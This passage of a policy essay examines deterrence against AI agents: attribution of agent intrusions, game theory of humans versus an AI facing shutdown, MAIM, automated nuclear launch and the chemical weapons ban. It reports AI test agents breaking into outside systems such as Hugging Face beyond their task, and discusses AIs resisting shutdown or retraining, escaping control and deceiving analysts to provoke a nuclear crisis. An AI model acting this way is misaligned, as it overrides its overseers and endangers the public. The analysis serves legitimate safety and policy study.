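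These figures depend on the invented starting numbers and on the assumption that accidents leave the same traces as ordered attacks. But governments have faced a similar problem with human attackers. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes the uncertainty over Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computers that investigators traced to China. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the intruders could also have been Chinese civilians acting on their own or another country imitating China.

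### Whom a threat could influence

A threat of punishment can prevent an attack only if it influences someone who could have stopped the attack, most obviously the state. A state considering ordering an attack can weigh the threat if it believes it might get caught. If its AI agent attacks without an order, no official was considering an attack, so the threat can only have influenced how carefully the state controlled the agent.

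Some states may give up control to make their threats more credible. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want a "cyber dead hand," a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the leadership or cut the country off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Such a system would remove doubts about whether the state would retaliate, but it could also react to a false alarm. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into deploying these systems before fully testing them.

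The developer is a promising target because it can change how a model behaves. In the simulation of Claude Mythos 5's incidents, Anthropic's later models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. Companies also have money and customers to lose. But a government has little power over a developer that does no business in its territory, and the developer of an open-weight model can't correct the copies that other people are running.

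The operator runs the agent and decides what instructions it gets and whether it can reach the internet. A bank or a software company will take precautions if it fears prosecution or a large damages award, but a criminal using a stolen account will probably expect to escape both. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it was unusually easy to know whom to hold responsible.

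Companies that host the computing power are easier to find, since large data centers are hard to hide. They can also cut off an agent during an attack, possibly before a foreign government has worked out whom to contact. Threatening them with fines would encourage them to check their customers, but it would do nothing about hijacked computers, whose owners are victims themselves. Threatening a data center with military force would be much more dangerous. Generous and colleagues ask how far a strike on one would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. They call for international agreements on these questions.

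### Threatening the agent itself

A threat of punishment might in principle deter an AI agent because, unlike a cloud of gas, an agent can change its plans when it learns what they would lead to. The punishment would have to interfere with something the agent is trying to achieve. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. They had no savings or liberty to lose, and a threat of sanctions against the United States would have been irrelevant to their task.

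Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They recommend preparing for its escape instead, with dedicated response teams and a computer disconnected from all networks for studying such systems. They also want defenders to stop publishing their plans, because developers train new models on public text.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that threats would fail under current law but think that changing the law could make them work. They consider future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Such an AI would legally be its owner's property, and an owner who discovered its goals would shut it down or retrain it. The AI would expect this whether or not it broke the law, so a further penalty would add no deterrent, much as the threat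 of prison means little to someone who already expects execution.

They represent the conflict as a game with invented payoffs. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the AI gets and the second is what humans get. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
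| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

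Giving the AI a right not to be shut down might not solve the problem. Humans would still want to make it work for them, and they would have to leave it a payoff of more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better by leaving it alone. These amounts total more than 4,000, so humans could meet both conditions if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honoring a right that made them give up so much.

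Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, and peace becomes the better choice. The AI would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. The evidence that trade promotes peace all comes from people and states. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

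Salib and Goldstein raise several objections to their own proposal. Different payoffs would produce a different game. After the change in the law, each side would still do best to attack if it expected the other to attack, so peace would require trust. An extremely powerful AI might have nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trading with them. A weaker one might use its earnings to become that powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them the right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Penalties would depend on how much an offense helped the AI gain power, since the offense might not have done any harm yet.

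Their figure of 1,667 trades also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. They write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. It could do more damage than that. If the AI values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 / 0.001 = 3,000

which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might discount the future much more steeply. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on their model, says that there is almost no other formal analysis of strategic conflict between humans and AI, so there is little to check the result against.

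A more basic problem with the proposal is that a 2026 agent that runs for one task and then stops has no use for property, so a fine would not change its plans. Salib and Goldstein don't claim otherwise, since they consider today's systems too weak to need deterring. Their argument is more relevant to later systems with lasting goals of their own.

### Punishing carelessness

If nobody ordered an attack, a government can still punish whoever failed to prevent it. A threat can influence the people who decide how to test and contain an agent, even if it can't influence the agent. Suppose that better containment costs $100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 to 2 percent. A penalty above

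$100 million / 0.08 = $1.25 billion

would make containment worth paying for, as long as investigators could always trace the accident.

This approach also makes an accident a much less useful excuse. In the bank example, the suspected state was responsible for its software whether or not it gave an order, so a victim that punishes both orders and accidents can act on 97 percent confidence. However, the penalty for an accident would have to exceed what the state could gain by disguising an order as an accident. That gain was $2 billion in the example, so a penalty of $1.25 billion would not deter the state.

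States have good reasons to punish an accident less severely than an ordered attack. Full retaliation could turn a software failure into a war, and states that expect it would hide their accidents. Within two days of starting to shut down the test, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, which it might not have done if it had expected the harshest possible punishment.

But adding a milder punishment can also undermine deterrence, according to a model by Baliga and colleagues, whereas adding a more destructive one always strengthens it. When the evidence is uncertain, the defender is tempted to choose the weaker response even where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. At 61 percent confidence this is no loss, since the defender would otherwise have done nothing, but at 80 percent the weaker response might replace a stronger one. A government can reduce the temptation by announcing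 in advance how it will respond to each kind of finding. The model supports such commitments, but the best commitment does not require harsher retaliation after every attack and may involve less when the culprit is especially unclear.

### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, so that it isn't worth trying. The defender doesn't need to know who is attacking or why. Strong defenses also block an agent that nobody could have deterred.

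In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that good security practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The intrusions by test agents fit this finding fairly well, since many relied on weak passwords or leaked logins.

A more capable agent might still find methods that good practice doesn't cover. Persistence also matters more than it used to, because software can keep trying at very little cost. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

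1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Cutting the chance of success per attempt to 0.001 percent reduces the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds to about 1 percent. A defense that was good enough against a human burglar who gave up after ten tries may therefore need to be much better against an AI agent that can try 1,000 times.

AI can also help the defender. Oesch and colleagues trained attacking and defending agents in turn and found that each could adapt to the other's improvements. They also describe an experiment in which a computer system detected that its attacker was a language model and changed its replies to make the attack fail. But they warn that a good defense costs more than an attack, particularly an automated one, and that many organizations can't withstand even today's threats. A large bank can pay for constant testing and repairs, but a small hospital may need its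 government to pay.

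## Mutual assured destruction and its proposed AI counterpart

No state can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so the nuclear powers have relied on the threat of retaliation to deter one. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither has a good reason to start a war. In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a counterpart for AI, in which states would refrain from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. MAD depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas the AI proposal depends on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. The proposal also addresses what governments build rather than what AI agents do.

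### What MAD needs

Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon, who takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, builds on it in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. This power restrains both sides only under certain conditions:

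1. Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker.
2. The victim can see the attack and tell who launched it.
3. Leaders control their weapons, which fire on their orders and at no other time.
4. The damage would be worse than anything either side could gain.

AI seems most likely to threaten the survival of the weapons. Suppose a state has 200 missiles, and an enemy with excellent sensors can destroy each one with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. On average ten survive. The chance that none does is

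0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about one in 28,500. Even at 99.9 percent per missile, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single missile could destroy a city.

The calculation assumes that each missile fails independently. An attacker who disabled the command network might stop them all at once, and AI could be good at finding a way in. Fearon replies that a state can disconnect that network from all others. The state can also deliver bombs without missiles, perhaps by smuggling small ones into the attacker's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. And because nobody can rehearse a strike on an entire arsenal, the attacker would risk losing its cities if a plan never tested in real conditions failed.

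Submarines are a harder case because they survive by hiding. In the Modern War Institute essay, Rehman describes how AI might detect a submarine's wake or the slight changes it causes in water temperature. But the submarine's owner could use AI too, for example to run underwater drones that imitate the submarine. Rehman expects the advantage to shift back and forth between detection and concealment.

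He and Fearon are probably right that AI won't abolish MAD, but leaders might believe that it has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a state might become more willing to fire on ambiguous warnings if it merely believes an enemy can locate its weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task.) Fearon's reassurance also covers only what states could do with AI, and he writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

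Scholars disagree about how well MAD has worked. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites studies finding that nuclear-armed states were less likely to go to war and that crises involving them were more likely to end without violence. It also cites a critique of such results that used different and arguably better methods. Nuclear weapons do seem to deter major nuclear attacks on the owner's homeland, but scholars dispute whether they are useful for anything beyond self-defense. Some point to a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which may help explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam. An AI policy modeled on MAD would therefore follow a precedent whose success scholars cannot fully explain.

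### What MAIM threatens

The AI counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), was proposed by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the possibility that one state will build superintelligence before the others. That state might use it to invent weapons that overwhelm other states' forces, perhaps including nuclear ones, or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

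The path that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to design better AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, argue that a state that started this process could leap far ahead of rivals who had been only months behind. A rival that saw it coming could respond in several ways, each more severe than the last:

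1. Spy on the project to learn how far it has progressed.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by degrading the training of a new model.
3. Attack its computers openly.
4. Destroy its data centers with missiles.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states can carry out such threats because AI projects are easy to damage. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

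States would have these options without any doctrine, and fear might lead them to use missiles before trying milder measures. MAIM is meant to make their behavior more predictable. Governments would tell one another which kinds of AI research they consider intolerable and how they would respond to each, starting with the mildest measures. They would keep talking as the technology changed and eventually let others verify what their data centers were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as MAD, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

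MAIM does not deter an AI agent. The security test that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face was not a government's attempt to build superintelligence, and the agents had no reason to care whether China might sabotage an American data center. At most, MAIM could delay the creation of a future agent that nobody could control. If that agent had already copied itself elsewhere, destroying the original data center would not stop it.

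Still, MAIM avoids a problem with most threats to punish attacks by AI agents. An agent may choose its target by itself, but people decide whether to build a data center and train a model in it, and a threat can influence that earlier decision.

### How MAIM compares with MAD

| What MAD needs | Under MAD | Under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of a first strike | Both sides can still retaliate | Both sides' AI projects must stay vulnerable |
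| A visible attack with a known sender | Satellites and radar track the missiles | Spies must judge a rival's progress, and the sabotage may be secret |
| Leaders in control | Governments own the weapons | Companies build most of the systems, and might lose control of them |
| Unacceptable damage | The loss of cities | The loss of an AI project, unless the conflict escalates |

MAD is stable when neither side can disarm the other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts this logic because it depends on each side's ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging preemption by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a bomb. The reply is fair, but it means that MAD's long record is little evidence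 that MAIM would work.

Mazarr, Rehman and a third RAND colleague argued earlier that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that a saboteur needs to hit only the few largest data centers. That may be true now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that such data centers will at some point become unnecessary because of better algorithms, better chips and methods for spreading training across many sites.

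Keeping AI projects vulnerable could also make agents harder to contain. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But some of the precautions that protect a project from saboteurs also help contain its agents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its intrusions, and isolation would also make a training system harder for a foreign intelligence service to reach.

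#### Seeing the danger and the saboteur

In the Modern War Institute essay, Rehman doubts that anything will reveal the first superintelligence as clearly as airborne radioactive particles revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. He expects neither side to know for certain when AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and thinks people may take a while to agree that a system is superintelligent. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already surprised Americans with how much it achieved at low cost.

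A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without need, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of approaching superintelligence in a given year. If it does, spies notice 90 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, they raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

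(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two attacks in three would hit a project that posed no such danger. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 percent, the figure would rise to 0.83. These numbers are invented, but they show why MAIM needs verification more than its supporters' talk of sabotage might suggest.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research program would be a clear enough reason to act, and that most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit by shutting down the American power grid. The comparison gives their argument limited support, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a research program can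 cross a line without outsiders noticing. Mazarr quotes his earlier RAND essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side studies the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if its owner doesn't know who the saboteur would be. This is true of the decision to start a project, but after a suspicious failure the owner has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. In early July 2026, OpenAI's test agents overloaded one of the company's internal services until it failed. If the United States and China had been threatening to sabotage each other's AI at the time, somebody might well have suspected China.

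#### Who is in control

Cold War leaders owned their nuclear weapons and could count the other side's, but private companies lead AI development. Rehman worries that a company might conduct cyber espionage against a foreign rival without its government's knowledge and start a conflict. A government might also promise to stop research that it has no legal power to stop.

The threat deters only if the right people hear it and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the leaders on each side think their rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a means of domination. Leaders who think AI is just another useful technology will not expect anyone to bomb a data center over it.

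#### What the threat costs

Critics from RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as it would lose to sabotage. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *G* be the gain from reaching superintelligence first, *K* the cost of trying, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *K*

If the prize is worth twenty times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter anyone. Now suppose that sabotage also leads to a wider conflict, with additional damage *D*. The condition becomes

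(1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *D* > *K*

and if *D* is as large as *G*, a chance of 47.5 percent is enough. The fear of what might follow the sabotage therefore does much of the deterring, which means that a version of MAIM with no risk of escalation might not deter much at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. It might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but a state that had already decided to ignore every warning might speed up its work instead.

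Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how escalation could happen. In their scenario, AI projects become so good at repairing software flaws and spotting intruders that spying and covert sabotage stop working, and states can only attack a rival's project with missiles. One state then mistakenly concludes that a nuclear-armed rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires at the building.

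They don't reject deterrence on these grounds, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and they can't tell which is more dangerous. They are also undecided about how deterrence would affect the AI systems themselves. A slower race would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but states in a standoff might also train their systems to seek power over an enemy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that complaints about MAIM are often really about the race to superintelligence. They are right about uncertainty and misjudgment, which would exist without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

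Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to justify such risks. He expects many small, uneven steps and a growing number of separate dangers, including AI systems that cause harm without anyone's direction. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI while making their own infrastructure and societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors helping the AI industry withstand attacks better. These plans would give up the leverage that MAIM depends on. But unlike a threat to sabotage a foreign data center, stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids would protect them even from an agent that nobody had ordered to attack.

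### A third party that sets two states against each other

MAD is a relationship between two sides, but nuclear strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear-armed states against each other or worsens a crisis between them. Most writers have imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power or an ally that wants its protector to intervene, and some as a terrorist group.

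*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that an AI agent could also cause a nuclear crisis. The agent would be "self-sovereign", meaning that it earns the money for its own computing and keeps itself running without human involvement. It might do small jobs for people or steal from poorly protected cryptocurrency exchanges. It would be hard to shut down because it would not run in one company's data center. It could cause a crisis by deceiving the people who watch for an attack, without touching any nuclear system.

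In one of Panda's scenarios, an agent posing as an anonymous human analyst becomes a trusted source on state B's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base, and rival state A believes it. In another scenario, A and B are competing to regulate advanced AI, and their rules threaten the computing the agent relies on, so the agent could benefit from a crisis. Together, the two scenarios form the following chain.

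| Step | How speculative is it? |
|---|---|
| An agent pays for its own computing | Very. Panda thinks such agents are getting closer, but in 2026 Claude Mythos 5 couldn't raise the money for a phone number |
| A and B threaten its supply of computing | Not very, since governments already restrict advanced chips |
| The agent works out that a crisis would help it | Extremely. It needs a lasting goal and a plan that covers the politics of two countries |
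| It builds a reputation as a missile analyst | Partly. Agents have invented human identities, but Panda's agent would have to be right about missiles for a long time |
| It publishes false evidence about B's warheads | Not very, since people already make convincing fake images with AI |
| A's intelligence service believes the evidence | Fairly. A could check its own satellites, and Panda notes that A would also have to lack AI good enough to expose the fraud |
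| A raises the readiness of its forces | Not very, if A thinks it has less warning time |
| Somebody launches a nuclear weapon | Very. Leaders would still have to decide, and neither side has attacked yet |

The agent's motive is the weakest part of this scenario. Nuclear war could destroy the data centers and power stations the agent runs on, so it would have to want a crisis and be confident that the crisis would stop short of war. Governments have taken such gambles, but the AI incidents so far don't show a similar motive. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise in Claude's 2026 intrusions, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

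An agent could also set off a war that nobody was trying to start, which would not be catalytic war in the usual sense. While looking for computing power or the answers to a test, it could stumble into a military network during a crisis. Panda points out that even if A discovered an agent during a crisis, it might conclude that B was controlling it. Hugging Face took its intruder for a deliberate attacker, and in 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for break-ins by three teenagers. This is the more urgent problem because it requires only an intrusion like those of July 2026, a more sensitive victim and bad timing.

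### Handing the launch to a machine

Governments can also weaken their own control over nuclear weapons on purpose. The Soviet Union built the semiautomated system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, somebody first had to turn the system on. It then monitored radiation, tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't communicate with the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

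Perimeter made the ability to retaliate more likely to survive a first strike, but took the decision away from the leaders. It still left the launch to a human officer, but Russia is now developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Rehman considers Russia the only state that has expressed a willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Some American analysts want the United States to have a "dead hand" like Perimeter.

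Perimeter was meant for defense. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more worried that a state could use automation to get away with aggression. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. NATO may not believe the threat, because it has nuclear weapons of its own and carrying out the threat would be close to suicidal for Russia. But a computer set to launch when NATO troops cross a line would do so regardless of the consequences, unless somebody had programmed it to take them into account. A leader who turns on such a system resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

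To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz presented the Estonian scenario to British members of Parliament and to two samples of the British public. Each respondent read a vague Russian threat, an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat with an automated launch. Respondents found the explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. Automation added to this effect in at least part of each study, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent." In their 2026 article, they leave out this qualification and say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down.

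The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support higher military spending. The public, but not members of Parliament, thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation than under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this could help a state that wants to frighten its enemies, but they strongly advise against building such systems. A survey is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do with troops already in Estonia.

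Using automation as a threat also requires the enemy to believe that the system is on and that nobody will turn it off. A leader could secretly keep an off switch and so retain control over the launch. Without one, the leader couldn't stop the missiles if a sensor failed. NATO would have trouble telling whether the switch existed.

Using an AI agent for the launch would probably weaken the threat. A fixed rule is frightening because it leaves no room for reconsideration. An agent might reinterpret its instructions or decide that NATO's troops had not crossed the line. NATO could try to talk it out of launching or deceive it with false evidence that the troops had withdrawn. An agent could also launch too readily. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that in crises simulated by King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95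 percent of the time.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

That essay argues that no government will let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. Most importantly, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, will not give up the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects supports this, as it found none for making nuclear decisions.

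The argument is convincing when a leader is alive and able to give orders, but Soviet leaders built Perimeter in case they were killed, not because they trusted a machine's judgment more than their own. North Korea's 2022 declaration about automatic strikes also concerned an attack on its command system. Governments that fear losing their leaders in a first strike have a reason to arrange retaliation beforehand. Shorter warning times add to this pressure, and the AI Frontiers essay itself warns that weapons able to maneuver around sensors could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

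American law has called for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions since the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement a valuable first step but say much work remains. They also report that AI for nuclear operations is not a priority at the Pentagon, which for now is more interested in using AI for planning and intelligence analysis.

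These commitments have gaps. A later government can change the law or ignore the agreement, and neither country can easily check the other's software. Russia has been more ambiguous than either of them. The commitments are also vague. Rehman cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who says it is often unclear whether a promise to keep humans in the loop covers the software that assesses early warnings or recommends targets.

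That omission matters because a president with only a few minutes to decide depends on what others tell him. If AI software has mistaken other signals for missiles, or an agent like Panda's has planted false evidence, a human can make the final decision and still act on false information from a machine. A stronger pledge could require officers to confirm every warning through a second source that uses no AI, but the new weapons are reducing the time available to do so.

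## The ban on chemical weapons and treaty inspection as models for AI

A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches does not remove any warheads, but governments have gone much further with chemical weapons. According to OPCW (2023), 193 states belong to the treaty that forbids making, keeping or using them, and the civilian chemical industry continues to operate under it. People who want international rules for AI often cite the ban for this reason. It combines a stigma against using poison gas with inspections to detect it.

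### How poison gas became unacceptable

The ban on chemical weapons dates to a conference in The Hague in 1899, where governments promised not to fire shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed such shells. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald write that the delegates agreed largely because they didn't expect the promise to matter. Germany used chlorine in the First World War anyway, and argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

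After the First World War, American and British chemical companies exaggerated what new gases could do because they wanted protective tariffs, and officers in the gas-warfare departments did the same to keep their jobs. Opponents of gas repeated these claims, and the resulting panic put a ban on the agenda. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban instead. The other delegates accepted it, thinking it only repeated earlier promises and wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

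The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The protocol allowed states to make and store the weapons. As Price (1995) points out in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, most members also reserved the right to ignore it when fighting a state that had broken it. In practice, then, they had promised only not to use gas first.

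In the Second World War the armies in Europe kept their gas in storage. Historians usually attribute this to the fear of retaliation, public revulsion backed by the protocol, and the armies' lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald think the revulsion partly explains the other two. Officers had not prepared because gas was never accepted as a normal weapon, and leaders dreaded gas attacks more than firebombing, which could do at least as much harm. Fear of retaliation also can't explain why the United States didn't use gas against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, where they believe it would have worked very well and Japan could not have retaliated with gas.

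### The view that armies had something better

A less flattering explanation is that governments give up only the weapons they can do without. Price quotes a 1928 version of this argument, that the law restricts a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Gas depends on the wind, and masks protect trained soldiers from much of it. An army with plenty of artillery and aircraft can usually get the same result with explosives, so it gives up little by accepting the ban.

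The history of gas use fits this view fairly well. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan against China, Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria against its own towns. The victims mostly had poor protection, and the attackers often lacked a better way to dislodge them. Even the Pacific example is ambiguous, because American troops had flamethrowers and explosives for clearing caves.

Price and Tannenwald reply that military experts never agreed that gas was useless and have often judged it favorably. They are right that low usefulness can't fully explain the ban, since armies keep many mediocre weapons that nobody thinks of banning. Still, a norm is much easier to follow when it requires giving up little, so the norm and low usefulness probably both help explain the ban.

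If chemical weapons were banned because governments had substitutes for them, governments are unlikely to give up AI agents for hacking, because nothing else does the work as cheaply. They might give up particular uses that they don't need. If Price is right, even a promise that seems trivial today could grow into a strong norm, but that would take decades, some luck, and abstention from use. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio interview with Price, the presenters explain that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas, as they did to pictures of bombed cities. Companies and hackers already use AI agents every day, so the public may get used to the damage agents do before any norm forms.

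### What breaches did to the norm

Italy and Iraq broke the ban without arguing against it. Italy claimed Ethiopia did not deserve the treatment due to a civilized nation. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule and was defending its territory. In the 1920s, an American senator could argue openly that gas was kinder than bayonets and machine guns. Price and Tannenwald take the disappearance of this argument as a sign that the norm grew stronger even as states violated it.

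Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, interpreted that year's sarin attack in Syria the same way, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), he observed that this attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties from other weapons had not.

Later events have undercut his optimism. The norm influenced the Syrian government's statements more than its air force's conduct. OPCW investigators found that Syria kept undeclared munitions and went on to drop more sarin and chlorine. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

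A government that denies a chemical attack must at least lie about facts that investigators can check. A government whose AI agent has attacked a hospital could admit the attack and deny only that anyone ordered it. It could even join in condemning such attacks. The norm would survive, but a government that violated it could avoid disgrace without hiding much.

### The machinery of the convention

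The convention, in force since 1997, goes beyond the Geneva Protocol by covering possession as well as use. In Article I, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. This rules out using gas in retaliation. Members must also not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and they must destroy any chemical weapons they have.

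The drafters could not simply ban poisons, because industry needs many of them. They solved this with a rule known as the general purpose criterion. In OPCW's official text of Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it meets two conditions:

1. Its holder intends it for a permitted purpose.
2. Its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a cylinder that someone intends to drop on a hospital. A laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but if it kept five tonnes, inspectors could tell from the quantity alone that the stated purpose was false.

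The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken an AI model built to find new medicines, which normally avoided toxic molecules, and instructed it to seek them out. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds. No list could have included the unknown compounds in advance, but anyone who made one as a weapon would still violate the treaty.

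But inspectors need lists, so the treaty has three schedules of chemicals. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the first covers chemicals with little or no known industrial use and the second covers those with some. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. Members declare each year how much of these chemicals they produce, consume, store and transfer. In Britain, the energy department, DESNZ, implements the treaty. The government reports on individual plant sites, and the OPCW then inspects some of them.

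A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The host may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or switching off computers. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

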